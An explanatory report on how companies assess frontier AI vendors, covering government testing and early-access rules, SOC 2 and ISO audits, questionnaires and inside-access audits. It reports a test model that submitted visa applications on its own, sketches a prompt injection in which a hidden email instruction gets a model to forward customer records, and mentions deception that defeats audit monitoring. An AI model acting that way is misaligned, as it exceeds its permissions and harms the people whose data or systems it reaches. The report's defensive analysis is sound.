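# How companies assess the security of AI vendors, and who gets early access to frontier models

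## Who checks an AI company's security, and for whom

Vendor assessment is a customer's review of a supplier's security, both before signing a contract and while the contract runs. Banks, hospitals and software firms have long reviewed payroll providers and cloud hosts this way, often under the name third-party risk assessment. An AI vendor is a company that sells access to AI models or to products built on them. The few developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any time, are harder to assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Their models can write and run code, read whatever a customer connects to them and act on what they read. In 2026, some of the strongest models reached selected organizations weeks or months before general release, when any paying customer can use a model.

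Suppose a bank wants to use a frontier model to find and fix bugs in its source code and to answer questions about accounts using its customer records. The bank's security team has to decide whether to approve the plan. The team can read a long technical report from the developer, a certificate or two, and perhaps a news story about government testers who examined the model before launch. Most of this material is about something other than whether the bank can safely give the model access to its code and records.

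### Three questions about one purchase

The bank needs to know whether the vendor protects the bank's data (the prompts its staff type, the files they upload, and the logs of both) and the accounts that people and programs use to log in. It also needs to know whether the vendor protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Theft of the weights threatens the bank as well as the vendor, because a thief can run the model without safeguards and study it for weaknesses that also work against the bank's copy.

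How well a vendor protects customer data is a separate matter from whether its model behaves safely. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public web form, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them and found no compromise of its systems. Better protection for customer data at Anthropic would not have prevented the submissions, because they resulted from the model's own conduct.

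Security also depends on how the bank deploys the model. Suppose the bank gives the model a login that can read every customer record and send email. An outsider could then email the support address with a hidden instruction to forward the records elsewhere, an attack called prompt injection. If the model obeys, the records leave the bank even though nobody has breached the vendor's servers. A more robust model would ignore the instruction more often, but a login with fewer permissions would limit the damage when the model obeyed, and only the bank can restrict those permissions.

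People who buy AI services often treat these questions as one, which is a serious mistake. A clean certificate on data handling doesn't cover whether the model resists instructions hidden in emails, and a high score for resisting them doesn't show which of the vendor's employees can read the bank's prompts.

### Who answers, and who reads the answer

Developers publish the results of their own tests of a model in documents called system cards. Paid auditors write audit reports, which give their opinion on whether a company's stated controls exist and work. Buyers see SOC 2 reports most often. Government bodies review models, often before release and mainly for national-security risks, and customers do any remaining checks themselves.

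| Who checks | What the check mostly covers | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, in its system card | How the model behaves and what it can do | Anyone who reads the card |
| Government testers | Whether someone could use the model to cause harm on a national scale | The government, and the developer in part |
| An auditor whom the vendor pays | How the vendor protects data and accounts | The vendor, which shows the report to customers |
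| The customer's own staff | Whether this deployment is safe | The customer |

Only the last row describes people who work for the bank. The others have their own clients. Government testers want to know what the model could do for an attacker, which is closest to the bank's question about the model's behavior but is not really any of its three questions.

A recent pledge may widen the role of outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a two-page agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board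 committee that receives everyone's reports. If the companies follow through, outside auditors will examine how models behave as well as who has access to company systems. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, though, and the auditors' findings go to the board. Mascellino doesn't describe any step at which customers see them.

### What the US government tests

The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It has agreements with five US developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024. Google, Microsoft, and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson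 told Axios that both were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the fullest public account of CAISI's testing. CAISI tests models before and after release, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Experts from across government can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the worst the model can do. This is sensible for national security, but it means that a CAISI result may not describe the product the bank would buy, which comes with its safeguards on.

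On June 2, 2026 Trump added a second track with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days for two jobs. One was a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that call. The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can

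- ask the government whether a model in development is "covered";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access, meaning use of the model before general release.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, as press accounts often suggest. The government gets access first, then the trusted partners, then everyone else at a date the order leaves open. The plan therefore gives some buyers access before others by design. The order also directs agencies to help some organizations, including community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities, get covered models "where appropriate", so a small bank might qualify for access that a larger competitor has to negotiate.

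Section 3 doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, but people disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the White House asked OpenAI in late June to limit its next release, and that OpenAI executives said in a briefing that week that no voluntary framework existed yet. CNBC's sources later said that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early partners. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the White House called participation voluntary, and the sources disagreed.

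A White House official told Axios that the administration had finished the framework on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A day later, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Reports differ on how much the companies had already seen. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were waiting to see details on the day of the briefing. Politico reported that three of the four had read a draft beforehand and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. These reports could both be true if the final text differed from the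 draft. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Since August the administration has added duties around the framework. On October 9 its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies that they must report and fix security incidents involving their models, though Aydogan notes that its statement listed no penalties. The force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but that one of its leaders, the defense official Emil Michael, will build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.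 By mid-November the force was also discussing how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. All of this information goes to the government, and a bank may soon have to submit its own reports without being able to read its vendor's.

### Britain's testers lose access

For a time, the bank could at least rely on testing by a second government. The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it examine models before release. In September 2026, this stopped for some of the newest models. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold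 new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them.

A senior administration official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models, and that the request applied "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, and the UK AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

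On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The episode shows that a government tester's access depends on the consent of both the developer and the developer's home government, and either can withdraw it between one model and the next. During the few weeks the request stood, a British bank with "tested by the AI Security Institute" on its approval checklist would have had to rewrite the checklist or turn down the September models.

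### Why the bank cannot lean on the review

The bank can read very little about the government's reviews. In June administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes. Under the framework, the administration also would not disclose the covered companies, the criteria, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any outcome, according to a Cato Institute (2026) analyst. By September the dispute had led to a suit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) covered in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

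Some of the secrecy has a good reason. Campus Technology concedes that a published benchmark of hacking skill could help attackers measure and improve their own systems. Five Democratic senators suggested a way around this in an August 3 letter that called for a public framework and requested an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked how the government would decide that a model is a national-security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal, all of which a buyer would also want to know.

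However, publication would not change what the order's benchmark measures, which is how well a model can attack computer systems. That information is somewhat useful to the bank, since criminals may use similar models to attack it. But the benchmark doesn't cover how long the vendor keeps prompts, or whether someone with a stolen employee password could get into the bank's account.

Campus Technology warns that customers will not know which tests the government ran, what counted as passing, or how one model compares with another. The text of the order suggests there may be no passing standard at all. The only threshold it mentions determines whether a model is "covered", and a model meets it by being good at hacking. A vendor that advertises its model as a covered frontier model would be advertising how capable the model is, but a bank could easily take the label to mean that the model had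 passed a security check.

The review also reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, although many companies run them alongside the commercial services. The order ends with a standard clause stating that it creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a customer could not use it to demand the review's results. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. A bank that knows only that a review took place has almost no such evidence.

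### Participation as a signal

Some people in the security industry think the bank should give the review more weight than this. Lisa Falzone, president of the security-screening company Athena Security, told TechTarget in *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) that even a voluntary federal review "could become a meaningful trust signal in procurement." Tyler Saltsman of EdgeRunner AI predicted that the market would come to expect participation, especially from vendors that serve government, critical infrastructure or regulated industries. This has happened before with FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, and with SOC 2. Both began without any mandate, and purchasing departments now look for them.

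The argument has some merit. A developer that takes part must be organized enough to hand over an unreleased model under confidentiality terms. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that participants may also face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. A vendor with a lot to hide would probably prefer not to take part. CAISI also describes its agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements", so the bank can reasonably ask a vendor what it changed after the government's tests. A specific answer would be more useful to the bank than knowing that the vendor took part.

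But the people who spoke to TechTarget did so before the framework existed, and the comparison with SOC 2 now looks weak. A customer can read a vendor's SOC 2 report, but may have only the vendor's word that it took part in the framework. Participation also doesn't help the bank choose among the leading vendors, because all five developers with CAISI agreements can claim it. Using it as a criterion would mostly disadvantage smaller developers, which have fewer people to spare for a classified process and may be no less careful with customer data. Trevor Horwitz, the chief information security officer of the compliance firm TrustNet, saw value in finding problems earlier but told TechTarget that cybersecurity is "about risk management, not risk elimination." On the present evidence, government review is worth noting in the bank's file on a vendor, but it cannot replace any of the bank's own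 checks.

### The 2026 releases that made early access an issue

- **June 2:** Anthropic extends Claude Mythos Preview, through its restricted Project Glasswing, to roughly 150 more organizations, TechTarget reports.
- **Mid-June:** Anthropic revokes access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a Commerce Department directive, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).
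- **Late June:** OpenAI agrees to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, according to Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.
- **September:** Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations, as Stan reports.
- **September 22:** Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Kelly reports, amid the request to keep new models from UK testers.

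## Questionnaires, certificates and audit reports

Without the government's results, the bank assesses the vendor as it would any other supplier. Its staff rank the vendor by the systems and data it will have access to, send it questions, collect evidence and score the gaps. An executive then accepts or refuses the risk, and someone sets a date for the next review.

### Ranking the vendor and choosing the questions

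A bank starts by ranking its suppliers because it can have thousands of them and only a few people to review them. The reviewers ask what the supplier could read, what it could change, and how long the bank could manage without it. A tool that drafts slogans from public text goes in the bottom tier, where a short form is enough. The vendor in the bank's plan would read source code and customer records, so it goes in the top tier, and the reviewers will want audit reports as well as questionnaire answers.

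Large companies keep a library of security questions and pick from it for each supplier, mostly by hand. *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Nour Eldin, Sellami and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online HR platform, which would get questions about data privacy, cloud security and access control. A firm that maintains hardware would get questions about physical access and insider risk. Two questions on the same topic can also establish different things. A vendor could truthfully answer yes to "Is there a documented access control policy?" without ever having applied the policy. "Are user access rights reviewed periodically?" is a question about whether anyone acts on it. The buyer could go further and ask for the date of the last review and the number of accounts that lost access.

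For an AI vendor, the bank would add questions about how long the vendor keeps prompts, which employees can read them, whether it trains on them, and who can access the model's weights. But a frontier developer is unlikely to fill in a custom form for every mid-sized customer. It sends these customers to a web page of ready-made documents, such as OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where the bank's reviewers have to look for their answers.

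### Reading a SOC 2 report

The most informative of these documents is usually the SOC 2 report. To produce it, an accounting firm follows the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to examine the vendor's controls, which are specific safeguards such as closing a departing employee's accounts within a day. It can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, only parties who know enough about the vendor's system may receive the report, so vendors don't post it publicly.

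There are two types. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, typically 6 to 18 months according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. If the vendor has a rule about departing employees, a Type I report could show that the rule is sensible, and a Type II report could also show that the vendor followed it for a sample of real departures. For a top-tier vendor, the bank should insist on Type II.

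The vendor makes many of the important choices before the auditor starts. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) lists them: which services to include, which of the five categories to cover, which type of report to get, what period to examine and how to treat subcontractors. The bank therefore has to check that the report covers the product it is buying. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows the API Platform and ChatGPT Enterprise in scope for all three of the company's enterprise audit programs, but ChatGPT Business, its workspace for teams, for only two. A bank that piloted ChatGPT Business before moving to Enterprise would have had less audit coverage during the pilot.

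OpenAI's latest report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 and includes every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. A bank that reads it in December has no audited evidence about the last five months, during which OpenAI launched its GPT-6 models. Vendors often fill such a gap with a "bridge letter", an unaudited statement from management that nothing important has changed. The gap matters less when a new model runs on the same servers under the same rules than when a new product stores customer data in a new way.

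Next the bank should read the exceptions, the cases in which a control failed the auditor's test. Suppose the auditor sampled 25 former employees and found that two had kept their logins for a week after leaving. The auditor can still give a favorable overall opinion, so a reviewer who reads only the opinion page will miss the failure. Also worth reading are the vendor's written response to each exception and the list of things the auditor assumed customers would do themselves, such as removing their former staff from the account.

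Subcontractors are the easiest part of an audit report to overlook. Under the "carve-out" method, the examination leaves out a subcontractor's services, but the vendor must still describe those services and the controls it expects the subcontractor to have (Schneider Downs, *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*). The vendor's management chooses whether to carve subcontractors out or include them, according to an AICPA comparison hosted by the US Department of Labor (2022). AI vendors rely heavily on others for computing. OpenAI, for example, runs its products on outside cloud providers. If a vendor has carved out its cloud provider, the bank needs the cloud provider's report as well.

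### When the audit itself is weak

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved the results without proper review. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may be liable if the certifications they relied on are flawed.

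The allegations fit a concern that accountants had already raised. Dozens of software vendors now promise SOC 2 reports within weeks or even hours and refer clients to networks of accounting firms. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that some of the resulting reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it." The AICPA has since told the reviewers who inspect accounting firms to look for such reports. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who suspect a problem may compare about five of a firm's SOC 2 engagements. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewers will likely mark the work "nonconforming".

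The bank can do a rougher version of this by reading the column of test procedures in the audit report. KPMG's *Beyond compliance high quality SOC audits* advises that inspecting records or repeating a sample of transactions gives more persuasive evidence than asking staff how things work. If the column consists mostly of "inquired of management", the auditor largely took the vendor's word. This check probably matters less for a frontier developer, which can afford a careful audit, than for the small companies that build its models into their own products. A bank is likely to have many of those among its suppliers.

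Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee", because it confirms only that certain controls worked during a certain period. How much confidence an audit can support also depends on how much access the auditor had. Some auditors express this confidence as an assurance level.

### The two ISO certificates

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires a company to identify its risks, choose controls, assign responsibility for them and keep checking that they work. An outside certification body audits the company's management system, issues a certificate with an expiry date, and returns for shorter surveillance audits before that date. EY CertifyPoint (2025) issued Google Cloud's certificate, which runs from May 10, 2024 to May 14, 2027.

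The customer learns less from the certificate than from a SOC 2 report, because the certificate doesn't list the tests or their results. It does give the scope, which can be limited to particular services and offices, and it refers to the Statement of Applicability, the vendor's own list of the controls it applies and its reasons for leaving others out. An older Google certificate from EY CertifyPoint (2024) includes both. The bank should ask for the statement whenever a vendor offers only the certificate.

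ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. The company must have a system for finding and managing the risks of the AI it builds or uses, and an auditor checks that the system exists and runs. Buyers can easily read too much into the certificate. The standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", as Google Cloud acknowledges in *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page announcing its own certification. A developer could hold the certificate and still sell a model that follows instructions hidden in emails, as long as the developer had a working process for identifying that risk and deciding what to do about it.

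### The Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry group, has tried to supply the specific controls. Its AI Controls Matrix contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a model security domain with 13 controls for protecting the weights and countering threats such as poisoned training data and prompt injection. These controls are far more relevant to the bank's questions about the model than either ISO certificate is. In Bregkou's comparison, ISO 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 controls, partly covers 97 and omits five.

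The matrix comes with a 320-question form, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). A typical question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and the form has space for the vendor to justify each answer and supply evidence. A vendor can publish its completed form in the Alliance's public registry, STAR, where any buyer can read it.

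The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes several things a STAR listing can mean. At Level 1, the vendor assesses itself and nobody audits the answers. The vendor can also have the quality of its answers scored automatically, which earns a badge but still involves no outside auditor. Level 2 requires an independent assessment, which the vendor can add to an existing ISO or SOC 2 audit. When a vendor advertises "STAR", the bank should ask which level it has reached and for which questionnaire.

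Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) named Anthropic among the first companies to submit to the AI program. But in December 2026, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) showed only an ISO 42001 certificate and no completed AI questionnaire. OpenAI describes its services as "evaluated by" the registry on its *Security & privacy* page, although the badge there reads "Self-Assessment". The assessment behind the badge uses an older questionnaire for cloud services, dated June 2025. By August 2026, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) marked it "Deprecated" because OpenAI had not updated it in time. According to the registry, this doesn't necessarily indicate non-compliance, but buyers cannot get OpenAI's answers to the 320 AI questions there.

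### What the three largest vendors hold

Most of the available information comes from the vendors' own pages. Anthropic lists certifications only for its commercial products, and Google Cloud (2026) lists coverage for each service. It also has a separate list for Gemini for Google Cloud, its assistant for cloud customers.

| Document | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Type I and Type II | Type II, for the year to June 30, 2026 | Report covers the Gemini app, Gemini Enterprise and Generative AI on Vertex AI |
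| ISO/IEC 27001 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| STAR | ISO 42001 certificate only | Cloud self-assessment, out of date in August 2026 | Listed as compliant for Gemini for Google Cloud |

The three vendors differ little in the first three rows. A bank that required SOC 2 and both ISO certificates would screen out some small suppliers, but all three of these vendors would pass. To choose among them, the bank would have to read the reports and compare their scopes, exceptions and subcontractors.

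### What the law makes developers disclose

Two laws add to what developers publish voluntarily, though neither requires much that a bank's security reviewers could use. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must also give companies that build the model into their own AI systems technical documentation covering its intended tasks, its architecture, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. A bank can ask for this documentation if it builds its own assistant on a vendor's API, but generally not if its staff only use the vendor's finished chat product.

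The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its infrastructure adequately secure. They answer to the European Commission for this, and customers have no right to the results. The Act doesn't list the controls that would provide adequate security. In Bregkou's comparison, it fully covers only 50 of the matrix's 247 controls and has no counterpart for 85.

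California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The law prohibits materially false statements about how they manage those risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the bank can give the framework more weight than ordinary marketing. However, developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets or security.

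The law is of limited use to the bank mainly because it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Leaked customer records would rarely qualify. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The bank cannot rely on the law to learn of a theft that injures no one, so it should ask for a contract term that requires the developer to notify it.

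### Scoring the gaps and signing off

The reviewers then rate each gap by how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and look for ways to reduce the risk. Suppose the vendor's SOC 2 report doesn't cover its cloud provider's controls, the vendor keeps prompts for a month, and it won't say how many employees can access the model's weights. The bank can get the cloud provider's own report, and it can remove names and account numbers from prompts before they leave its systems. It can do little about access to the weights except record the risk.

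An executive then decides, and can usually approve part of the plan. The bank might approve the bug-fixing now and hold back the customer records until the vendor agrees to delete prompts sooner. The executive's signature matters because, as KPMG points out, management stays accountable to regulators, shareholders and customers for the tasks it hands to a supplier. The file should record who accepted each remaining risk and when that acceptance expires.

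A yearly review is a reasonable minimum for a top-tier supplier. An AI vendor may replace the model behind a service several times a year, so some events should trigger an earlier review. These include a new subcontractor, a security incident and a new permission for the model.

### What vendors write when buyers ask

The vendor's own answers are the weakest part of the process, and there is now some direct evidence on their quality. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the "FactSheet", a form that US state and local governments use when they buy AI. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public organizations, designed the form, which has 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, data, performance and governance. The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers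 scored each form separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, then settled their disagreements.

Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for it. For training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, and one vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". No performance results appeared in 21 of the forms, although 18 of those included a performance metric but no value for it. When vendors did give figures, they often wrote something like "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products.

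The interviews help explain this. Vendors treated the form partly as an advertisement, since the Coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. They also feared that competitors would read it, because public records laws can expose whatever a company sends to a government. Many could not have answered fully anyway, because they had built their products on a frontier developer's model and didn't know what data it was trained on. Some of the blanks on a small vendor's form are therefore gaps in what the frontier developers disclose. Several vendors suggested adding standard entries for the common models.

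These results may not fully apply to the bank. The vendors in the interviews had at most 200 employees and sold to local governments, and a confidential answer to a large customer might be franker than a public form. But the scores measured only how much a vendor disclosed, and nobody checked whether the answers were true.

### How many companies assess AI tools at all

Many companies have only recently started assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. In the 2025 edition of the *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*, an annual report by the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Accenture, 37% of respondents said their organization had a process for doing this. That edition surveyed a few hundred people in 57 countries. In the 2026 edition, which surveyed about 800 people in 92 countries, the share was 64%. Some of the increase may come from the change in who answered. The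 respondents were also mostly senior executives and security chiefs describing their own organizations, and a one-page form would count as a process.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* is less encouraging. The Ponemon Institute, sponsored by IBM, studied 600 organizations that had recently suffered a breach and found that 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Such organizations may be worse prepared than average, and IBM sells security services, so the figure is a poor guide to companies in general. Neither survey shows how often an assessment changed a decision, which would be more useful to know than how many companies do assessments.

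### What a clean result is worth

This example uses invented figures to show how much the bank can learn from a weak check. Suppose 10% of AI vendors have a serious weakness, and a questionnaire catches 40% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 vendors, 100 are weak and 900 are sound. The questionnaire misses 60 of the weak vendors and clears 855 of the sound ones, so 915 get a clean result. Of those, 60 are weak, so a clean result lowers the chance that a vendor is weak from 10% to about 7%.

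| Invented figures, per 1,000 vendors | Check catches 40% | Check catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak vendors with a clean result | 60 | 20 |
| Sound vendors with a clean result | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a vendor with a clean result is weak | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Chance that a flagged vendor is weak | 47% | 64% |

The clean result lowers the risk from 10% to about 6.6%, which is probably less of an improvement than most people would expect from 320 answered questions. A check that caught 80% of weak vendors would lower it to about 2.3%. In general, if *p* is the share of vendors that are weak, *c* the share of weak vendors that the check catches, and *f* the share of sound vendors that it wrongly flags, the risk after a clean result is *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

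Using both checks would reduce the risk to about 1.5% only if their errors are independent, which is a strong assumption here. If the vendor's managers wrote the questionnaire answers and the auditor mostly interviewed the same managers, both checks will tend to miss the same weaknesses. In the worst case, the auditor catches every vendor that the questionnaire would catch, so the questionnaire adds nothing. The bank therefore has good reason to spend its time on a different kind of evidence, such as records the auditor inspected or tests the bank runs itself, before it sends more questions.

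Nobody has published good estimates of the real rates that security reviewers can use for AI vendors. The bank can still use the calculation to test its own beliefs. Someone who thinks a clean questionnaire shows that a vendor is safe must believe either that serious weaknesses are rare or that vendors reliably reveal them when asked. The FactSheet study gives little support for the second belief.

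### The case for asking anyway

Questionnaires are useful partly because a reviewer can send one to hundreds of suppliers in the time it takes to arrange a single technical test. In the invented example, even the weak version finds 40 vendors with serious problems, nearly half of all those it flags. The bank may reasonably use only a questionnaire for a low-tier supplier with no access to anything sensitive.

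Questionnaires also let a buyer compare suppliers if the form is strict enough. The FactSheet's open text boxes let each vendor answer a slightly different question. A form like the AI-CAIQ avoids some of this by asking every vendor the same specific questions, though a "yes" is only as reliable as the evidence attached to it. A buyer who requires a date, a number or a document with each answer gets most of the benefit of both formats.

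Kuehnert and colleagues recommend against certifying quality on the basis of FactSheets alone, but found that agencies got more from the forms when they treated the answers as the start of a conversation. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". That proves very little, but the buyer can then ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the system.

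Finally, a questionnaire gives the bank the vendor's answers in writing. The bank can attach a signed answer about prompt retention to the contract, alongside a right to audit it, whereas a salesperson's assurance on a call is hard to prove a year later. If the signed answer is false, the bank may have a claim for breach or misrepresentation. The vendor's lawyers know this and will soften the wording where they can, so the bank has reason to call the vendor if "we delete" in the first draft becomes "we aim to delete" in the signed version.

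## Audits with inside access to an AI company

The bank can't enforce a signed answer until it finds out that the answer is false. Suppose the vendor has promised to delete prompts after 30 days. A reviewer who works from documents can read the deletion policy and perhaps look at a screenshot of the setting. An auditor inside the company can enter a marked test prompt, wait until day 31, and search for it in the database, the backups and the engineers' debugging files. If the prompt is still in a backup, the vendor hasn't kept its promise, even though the deletion policy is real.

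Interviews can show an auditor where practice differs from policy. A security manager will usually describe the official approval process, but an on-call engineer knows what people do when the service fails at night and nobody is available to approve anything. The auditor can check both accounts against the access logs. An auditor also needs to see unreleased models, because developers use them internally, sometimes with wider permissions than the public product has, and those permissions could include access to customer data.

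### What the auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed plan for audits with inside access to an AI company. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work on policy at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit institute to promote outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

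Under the plan, auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior (such as an agent deleting important files), information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Information security failures include theft of customer data as well as model weights, so the plan covers the bank's main worries.

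The paper argues that the audit should cover the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. The auditor might test the flagship model while a version built for one customer runs with weaker filters. Engineers might change a setting the week after the test. A company might also guard its public API well but leave the storage for its model weights exposed. The paper calls these mistakes "abstraction errors".

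For the same reason, auditors would look at computing hardware and at how the company makes decisions. A large block of unexplained computing time could mean that the company has trained a model without disclosing it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much they can prove, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An audit's level depends largely on how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the system works inside, and white-box access gives a full view, including the weights.

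| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, the model's written reasoning, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access to key systems, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
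| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, any process or decision, relevant internal messages, continuous monitoring | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware samples and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody yet knows about | Several million dollars a year |

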